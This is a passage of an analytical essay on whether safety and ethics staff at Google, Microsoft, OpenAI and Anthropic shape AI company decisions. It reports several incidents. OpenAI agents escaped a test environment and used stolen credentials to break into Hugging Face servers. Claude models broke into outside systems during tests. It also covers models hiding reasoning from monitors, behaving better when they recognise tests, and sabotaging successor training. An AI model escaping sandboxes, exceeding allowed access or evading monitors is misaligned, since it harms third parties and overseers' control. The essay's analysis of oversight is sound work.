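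Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both sides' accounts. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told employees that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before its deadline. He said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru had told Google she would leave unless it met several conditions, including naming everyone the managers had consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

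Gebru wrote that she had told public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. She said her managers then ordered her to retract it without discussion, and that her own manager could only read her the criticisms from a confidential document. She told Fortune (2020) that Google fired her over the email in which she described this to colleagues. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her vacation. Google cut off her email before she returned.

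Whichever account of the resignation is right, senior managers decided whether the paper could be published, and Gebru did not know who had advised them. If Dean's account is accurate, Google enforced a written rule, but it was a publication rule that bound the ethics researchers.

Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021, after locking her out of her account for about five weeks. The company told Axios that she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. A source quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) said she had been looking for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination, which is compatible with Google's account. Mitchell wrote that she believed the company was punishing the team for its distress over Gebru, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). NDTV reported that at about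 the same time, Dean apologized to staff for how he had handled Gebru's exit and Google said it would start grading executives on diversity goals.

Google moved the rest of the team under another executive, Marian Croak. This reduced the responsibilities of Samy Bengio, the senior manager whom Gebru and Mitchell had considered an ally, and he resigned in April. Within five months the team had lost him and both its leaders. The dispute was over research, though, so it is weak evidence of whether the team could have changed a product.

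### Microsoft's two ethics groups

Microsoft is a more useful comparison because it broke up its ethics and society team but kept its Office of Responsible AI. The team, which had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, helped product teams apply the principles that the Office had written. A former member told Platformer that people read those principles and did not know how to apply them (*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*).

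In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that top executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. When one employee asked him to reconsider, he refused. He also said the team was "evolving" rather than disappearing, because its work would move into the product teams. On March 6, 2023, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time.

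The two sides also disagree about what the team achieved. The team had warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could imitate living artists, and it proposed blocking their names. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. The company may have made some changes but rejected the one the team most wanted.

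Montgomery's plan had some basis. Recycling lasted at American colleges because coordinators had written it into other people's jobs, and Microsoft said it had been adding responsible-AI staff to its product teams for years. According to The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024), the number of people working on responsible AI rose from 350 to 400 during 2023, and more than half of the 400 did so full-time. But some of the additions were existing employees, so part of the growth may reflect a change in who is counted. The recycling comparison is also imperfect, because a product manager may miss a launch date by following an ethicist's advice, while a custodian loses nothing by collecting bottles.

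### Why the Office of Responsible AI survived

The office's work is part of Microsoft's release process. It writes the internal standard that products have to meet, and Microsoft reviews high-risk uses and new models before release. According to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), these reviews covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service. Each release therefore creates more work for the office, much as each court ruling did for personnel managers. The ethics and society team depended much more on product teams wanting its help, and it belonged to the part of the company under pressure to ship.

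The office also combines policy work with legal expertise, which became more valuable as governments began to regulate AI. Meyer and Rowan would say, less flatteringly, that the office survived because it caused less trouble than the team. On this view, an office that publishes principles and annual reports helps reassure customers and regulators, while a team that tells designers what is wrong with a particular product mostly causes delay.

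Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. About 30% of the sensitive cases came from staff who build custom systems for customers, which suggests that the procedure extends to ordinary commercial work. But these are the company's own figures, and they don't show how often Microsoft delayed or abandoned a product after a review.

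### Such staff since 2023

More recent research finds the occupation better established but still short of power. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, people tested for bias when a scandal or a determined colleague prompted them. Since 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated posts and regular procedures, and at some companies good documentation now counts toward an employee's performance targets. The review also describes a 2025 study by Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

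More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give ethics work lower priority than other AI development, and this complaint appears from the earliest papers through those of 2025. Practitioners still describe teams as badly understaffed and some posts as insecure. In one 2025 study, specialists had built their own procedures for testing fairness but had time for only superficial checks. Startups generally do worse than large companies.

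Studies have also found a gap between using fairness tools and achieving their purpose. A 2023 study found practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked results that made the model look fair. In interviews from 2025, some people who wanted to use these tools still did not know how the measures differed.

Five of the review's nine researchers work for Microsoft, though their conclusions are unflattering to the industry. A bigger limitation is that 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The review therefore has good evidence of what the staff experienced but poor evidence of whether products would have been worse without them. Most of the evidence also concerns fairness, privacy and transparency, where a company can often correct a mistake after release, whereas developers' safety policies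 deal with dangers for which a correction may then come too late.

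## Safety researchers and the Preparedness team at OpenAI

OpenAI adopted a written policy on such dangers in December 2023 and assigned a team called Preparedness to carry it out. Three people led the team in less than three years, none for a full year. In August 2026, however, OpenAI slowed work on an important new model because the model might have reached a danger level defined in the policy. According to the Financial Times, the company had split up the Preparedness team about a week earlier. This makes OpenAI a confusing case for the view that specialists make a safety policy binding.

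### What the policy requires and who decides

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

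Each capability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with only basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a danger with no real precedent. In cybersecurity, such a model might find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development. Until it has specified those safeguards, the policy requires it to "halt further development".

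Staff test each new model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the committee recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding protections. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, can do so without waiting for the committee, and appoints the committee's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, and one of its committees oversees the process.

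The specialists therefore only advise. Tilcsik's statisticians eventually moved into the posts that set the budget, but at OpenAI the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and a career in safety is unlikely to lead to that job. The 2025 policy doesn't mention a head of Preparedness. Whoever holds that post has to rely on good tests, persuasion and access to the chief executive.

OpenAI can also change the policy by the same procedure. It may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, describes the 2025 version as clearer than the previous one and better on the danger of a model acting against its developers' wishes inside the company. But it concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment",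 because the sections on safeguards give little detail on how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

### Three heads of Preparedness

The Preparedness team's first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning that included related safety work, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and stepped down about eight months later. He announced in April 2025 that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team, because he wanted to write code again after years as a manager.

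A spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams, with the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned that the job would be stressful. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, for the role. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

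| Head of Preparedness | Time in the post | Next job at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Healthcare applications |
| No successor announced | About March 2025 to February 2026 | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Implications of self-improving AI |

These moves are well documented, but the reasons for them are much less clear. Candela gave a personal reason, and nothing on record contradicts it. Madry moved to a field in which OpenAI was about to make rapid progress, so the company may have reassigned him more for his talent as a researcher than because of his safety work. It would be a mistake to assume that OpenAI removed either of them for being too strict.

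Whatever the reasons, OpenAI could reassign the person in charge of catastrophic risk as easily as any other manager. James Lam's rule for risk officers at E*Trade Bank was meant to prevent this by requiring a board committee's consent. Madry's and Candela's moves also suggest that the heads of Preparedness had training similar to their colleagues', since the company could also use them to improve its models or build products.

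### The July 2026 reorganization

OpenAI changed its safety organization twice in July 2026. First, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety and research under one executive, Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Heidecke joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. He rose from within much as Tilcsik's statisticians did, but faster, and held the senior post for only two years.

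According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of the month and gave responsibility for each danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. After about five months as head of the team, Scandinaro began to study the implications of AI that can improve itself.

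OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both describe separate leaders for separate dangers, and OpenAI doesn't claim in its statement that Scandinaro still leads the whole group. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call this arrangement a team. Whom the leaders report to matters more. If they report to a head of safety, as OpenAI says, one person can still compare the dangers and take a warning to top executives. If in practice they report to managers with launch dates to meet, their position is much like that of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

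OpenAI described the reorganization as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Jan Leike, a former head of safety research there, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favor of "shiny products". His opinion carries some weight, but he left in 2024 and now works for a competitor. OpenAI was also cutting back elsewhere. It had closed its video app, Sora, and Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left that year. The reorganization is therefore weak evidence that anyone wanted to weaken safety in particular. It could still have had that effect, since specialists who depend on colleagues' trust lose some of that trust every time the company rearranges its teams.

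### Other safety teams and the move to Anthropic

OpenAI had already closed three other teams that did related work. The best known was Superalignment, which the company set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. The team's leaders, Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Leike wanted the company to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and safety. OpenAI replied that it was willing to delay releases if its safety standard required it. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded a new AI company.

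The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work people do.) According to Fortune (2024), Brundage said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish, and that he expected people to take his warnings more seriously if they came from outside the industry. He mostly criticized AI companies in general, and Altman had commented on a draft of his resignation essay.

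The third team, Mission Alignment, had only seven members when OpenAI moved them to other teams in early 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company by August. The Next Web calls this team the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its job as promoting the company's mission. So its closure probably mattered less for the safety policy.

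Leike and Brundage explained their departures publicly, but most people who left did not. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for all of them but suspected that many shared his view that the company was close to AGI and unprepared for it.

Several of those who left went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on alignment, moved there in August 2024 but left within about six months. According to *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026), Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher, joined Anthropic in January 2026. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI a month later.

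This movement is consistent with Schneider's theory that people who don't fit an organization tend to leave. It may be good for the researchers, and even for AI safety overall if they accomplish more at Anthropic, but it leaves fewer people at OpenAI to push for a strict reading of its policy. OpenAI can replace their expertise by hiring from Anthropic, as it did with Scandinaro, but a new arrival has to learn who makes decisions and earn their trust from scratch.

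### The October 2026 dismissals

The most serious dispute between OpenAI and its safety staff grew out of a security failure. In July 2026, the company disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. According to a congressional letter from Rep. Casar's office, the intrusion appears to have happened several days before OpenAI knew of it. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

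About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

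The three researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says communicating with METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access to help with recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni thinks the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three also deny leaking concerns about a new model to The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it didn't describe them.

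Outsiders can't judge OpenAI's motive from this evidence. Three people who worked on safety lost their jobs soon after a damaging investigation, which is reason for suspicion. But people who work with outside investigators handle more sensitive information than most employees, so they have more chances to break rules about handling it. Both explanations could be true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

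Earlier dismissals are just as ambiguous. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information (The Decoder). Aschenbrenner says he had received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*). In early 2026 the company fired a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. It said she had discriminated against a male colleague, but she called the allegation "absolutely false" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*).

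Even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious. Korbak's work with METR was the kind of link to outsiders that gave Taylor's environmental analysts their influence, and colleagues who don't know exactly why he was dismissed can't be sure which conversations are safe. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three made this argument in a letter whose recipients included the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, which are supposed to oversee the policy.

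The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. Instead, on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations to assess its models from inside the company. METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. One of the four, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. So outsiders will get more access to the models, but OpenAI will keep considerable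 control over what they can publish from its staff.

### The slowdown of August 2026

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is the strongest evidence that the policy affects the company's decisions. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring of the model.

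OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models where it applied. OpenAI also reported great cost and delays to its research.

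The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, but that the safeguards were now good enough for release. In one test, the previous model tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. In a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 59% for the previous model.

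OpenAI stopped expensive training runs while it was still unsure, though it could have waited for more tests before saying anything. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to do this. The slowdown is much better evidence of concern for safety than a published policy or a highly paid post, because OpenAI gave up time and computing power in a competitive market.

But the policy was responsible for only part of it. According to OpenAI, the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to secure the systems in which the company trains models. Congress and the press were also paying attention by then. The pause in Astra work has the clearest link to the policy, since OpenAI announced it on August 7 together with the finding about the threshold. It's hard to know whether the company would have been as careful if its agents had not just attacked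 someone else's servers.

OpenAI also did less than a strict reading of the policy would require. The policy calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards for a Critical model, but some training and evaluation of Astra continued throughout. OpenAI could reply that its new security requirements were those safeguards and that it stopped whatever failed to meet them. The 2025 text said OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical, but on August 18 the company was still promising that update. It was writing the detailed rules while deciding whether its own model complied with them, which is a bad time for a developer to write them.

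It is also unclear what the specialists contributed, because OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. The Preparedness team may deserve much of the credit, even if it no longer existed in its old form, because someone had to define the threshold and develop the tests that Astra triggered.

Earlier uses of the policy suggest that it didn't depend on having a strong head of Preparedness. In July 2025, OpenAI had not replaced Candela, but it still treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological dangers. It had begun strengthening its safeguards the month before. In December 2025, OpenAI still had no new head and was planning as if each new model might reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. These decisions burdened OpenAI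 less than the 2026 slowdown did, since a High rating calls for safeguards but not for stopping development. Still, they show that regular tests and committee reviews can continue while the senior specialist post is empty.

### Risk staff inside other teams

The August slowdown also gives some support to OpenAI's new safety structure. When Mark Chen, the chief research officer, merged safety with research, he told staff that safety work should influence decisions about models and products earlier and more directly. Earlier involvement would address the late consultation that interviewees described to Ali and colleagues as a problem. A cybersecurity specialist who works beside the people training a model can raise a problem before it delays anything, and may notice things that never reach a formal report. Spreading the work might also reduce the "organizational licensing" that Pernell and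 colleagues described at banks, since managers could no longer leave caution to a separate team.

The main drawback is that an embedded specialist may find it harder to say no, because they share the team's deadlines and may share its manager. Critics of the merger argued that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to block a product than one that reports separately. This seems right, but OpenAI's separate teams could not block a release either, so they had less authority to lose than a bank's risk officer might.

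Dividing the work by subject can also leave combined dangers unnoticed. According to the 2025 policy, a model skilled at hacking and able to act alone for long periods could get around OpenAI's monitoring, which would make every other danger harder to track. A cybersecurity team and a biology team might each judge its own risk acceptable and miss how they interact. At a bank, the chief risk officer is supposed to catch such gaps. At OpenAI, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could assess the combined risks, but they would need enough time and information to do it well.

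One slowdown isn't enough to show which arrangement is better. It came so soon after the reported split that staff were still using tests and habits from the old structure. Better evidence would be how staff handle a model that approaches a threshold a year or two later, when they aren't worried about a recent security incident.

### Months at OpenAI and a decade at the budget agency

The budget agency Tilcsik studied took about ten years to use its formula in full, while Scandinaro had roughly five months as head of Preparedness. Comparing them by time alone is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because the company releases several models a year and a budget office repeats most of its decisions annually. A head of Preparedness may face more important decisions in half a year than a budget officer does in three years. But winning colleagues' trust takes time, and it is no faster at an AI company.

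The comparison also favors OpenAI on speed. Its policy was less than three years old when the company slowed Astra, whereas officials were still mostly overriding the agency's formula when it was that old. OpenAI didn't need to wait for a generation of managers to retire, because an alarming incident and a clear test result persuaded the existing leaders to act. But those leaders can decide differently next time than they did in August. The agency's change was more secure because people who believed in the formula had taken over the posts that set the budget.

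The statisticians succeeded after a long wait only because enough of them were still there when the senior posts fell vacant. At OpenAI, most of the people who might have done something similar have left or changed jobs. Leike, Sutskever, Schulman, Brundage and Heidecke have left the company, while Madry, Candela and Scandinaro each gave up the Preparedness post for other work.

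## Safety staff in senior posts at Anthropic

People with a background in AI safety have held senior posts at Anthropic from the beginning, because they founded the company. Business Today (2026) describes the founders as OpenAI executives who left because they were worried about commercialization. If control of the senior posts were enough to make a rule binding, Anthropic's safety policy should have been binding from the start. The company has carried out much of the policy, some of it despite real drawbacks for the company, but in February 2026 its leaders removed the commitment most likely to stop them. Tilcsik's statisticians, by contrast, applied the formula they had inherited when they took charge.

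### What the founders believed

Several founders had worked both on making AI safer and on making it more capable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on practical problems in AI safety and later led research at OpenAI. Daniela Amodei, the president, oversaw safety and policy there. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who trained as physicists, are best known for showing that language models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Some founders also helped build GPT-3, the 2020 model whose success led much of the industry to scale up its models in the same way.

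The founders came to the company believing that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that a careful developer should be among those building it. Amodei calls the resulting strategy a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises standards for the others. In a reply to a critic, printed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says the strategy works far better if the company is at the frontier.

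The two beliefs usually don't conflict. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons costs money, but Anthropic can pay for it and still have one of the best models. The beliefs do conflict when a rule requires the company to stop while its rivals carry on.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the July 2026 version, the officer approves decisions to develop or release a model, interprets the policy in unclear cases, reviews major contracts, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The company's experts regularly report on the risks of its models, and the officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether each report is good enough and what to do next. The officer has considerably more power than OpenAI's policy gives its safety specialists, who can only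 advise.

McCandlish held the post first, and Kaplan took over in October 2024. Both were founders with senior technical jobs (Kaplan was chief science officer), so nobody at Anthropic could overlook the officer the way product managers overlooked the ethics teams Ali and colleagues studied. But a bank would not normally let an executive who helps run the business also serve as its chief risk officer. Kaplan had to judge the dangers of models that came out of research he helped to lead. He would have understood those dangers better than most outsiders, but may have found it harder to see them as a reason to stop.

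The policy also doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The two of them propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

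### How staff can report a breach

Anthropic's employees can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own name. In the version in force in May 2025, Anthropic described a process for sending anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which was poorly suited to complaints about the officer. Staff can now choose between the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting policy, which also lets employees ask informally whether something would be a breach.

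The board receives a quarterly summary of these reports and must be told promptly of any confirmed breach that affects safety. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. An engineer who sees a colleague skip a required test therefore has a safer option than the one available to Dave, the ethics worker who left his company because he expected to become an unprotected whistleblower. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the number or outcomes of reports, so outsiders can't tell whether staff use the process or trust it.

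### The safeguards of May 2025

The policy's most visible effect on Anthropic's actions came in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. It had not established that the model could do this.

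ASL-3 includes classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. It also includes tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and special access for trusted users whose legitimate work the classifiers would block. These measures use computing power and annoy some customers. Anthropic described its plans for them in October 2024, months before it needed them, and kept them in place afterward.

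Specialists also did much of the work. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic after a PhD, wrote that he had developed defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into production. Here the written rule set a deadline for safety staff and gave the company a reason to fund their work, much as NEPA did for the Bureau of Reclamation's biologists.

Anthropic relaxed the security standard on May 14, about a week before applying it. Until then, the only insiders the company did not have to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The change added other sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to it. That argument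 is reasonable for biological weapons, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company did not yet have to meet the standard.

### Lapses the company disclosed

Anthropic has published more of its own failures than a company would need to if it cared only about appearances. In October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy's first version:

| What Anthropic did | What it did about it |
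|---|---|
| Finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the deadline to six months |
| Changed its tests of how well a model works alone, without updating the policy | Clarified the policy |
| Left out some basic techniques for getting a model to do its best on a test | Began to track such gaps |
| Did not design one set of tests to show the required safety margin | Replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement |

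The company judged that none of these lapses had made its models much more dangerous, and it is probably right about the three days. The remedies matter more, because for the deadline and the safety margin Anthropic closed the gap between rule and practice largely by changing the rule. It said that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. Both may well be true, but the statisticians at Tilcsik's agency could not have changed their formula every time a payment departed from it.

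Anthropic disclosed more serious problems in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August, when it was collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

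These were failures of testing and monitoring, not obvious breaches of the policy. But Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers, did not know for about seven months that an AI system had broken into a stranger's computers. It found out while preparing evidence for an outsider, which supports Taylor's view that internal staff do better work when someone else may check it. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, it later backed away from that letter.

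The August 2026 risk report disclosed further problems with how Anthropic trains and supervises models, several of which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one case, AI agents had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. In another, a production training run directly trained a model on misaligned behavior. Anthropic had also often graded models in ways that put pressure on their written reasoning, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but tells monitors less.

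### How the policy has changed

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy eight times. Some revisions made the policy easier to comply with, and others made it stricter.

| Revision | Main changes | Effect on the company's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Less frequent full tests, fewer fixed methods, more duties for the officer | Mostly looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs, but no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
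| May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Looser |
| February 2026 | No commitment to stop regardless of competitors, but regular risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 (two revisions) | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
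| July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research, fewer staff see complete risk reports, and the company must disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

The February 2026 rewrite is the most important. Before it, Anthropic had committed not to train or release a model unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It now divides its measures into those it will carry out alone and those it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the second group unilaterally. Anthropic says its published goals are not "hard commitments".

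Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development. The paused company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and its influence on the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

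Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the rewrite in a list of nine criticisms of the company because the new version dropped the commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Calvin's criticism is hard to dismiss because a commitment to stop matters most when stopping is expensive.

The old rules were also becoming harder to satisfy. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting more difficult and more subjective than it would like. To its credit, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It had released a practice version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October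 2025, before the policy required such a report.

The senior staff who were committed to safety kept testing models, published more than before and gave outsiders a larger role, but they also decided in advance that they would not be bound to stop alone. Anthropic's leaders seem to have changed the commitment partly because they thought they might otherwise have to keep it. If they had adopted the policy only for show, they would have had less reason to rewrite it, because they could have kept the stricter text and ignored it.

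### METR's review of the risk report

A policy can fail to achieve its purpose even when a company follows it in full, which is called a means-ends gap. The best available evidence on this is METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals their developers had not intended. For example, a model used inside the company could secretly sabotage the training of its successors.

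Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims to argue that risk is low. It claims, for example, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behavior unnoticed, and that the company's monitoring and security would probably prevent much of the harm from a misaligned model. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and behave better as a result.

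Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do such damage, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

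The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from the internal version of the report and did not yet have wider access to the company. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR changed none of its conclusions. These conditions might have made METR more lenient, so its criticisms are more credible.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more for the policy than the agreement itself. Anthropic wrote the report, sought feedback and had outsiders check it, so it did much of what the policy asks. But if the risk was low mostly because the models were limited, it will not stay low as they improve, and the result is little evidence of how well the policy would work with more capable models.

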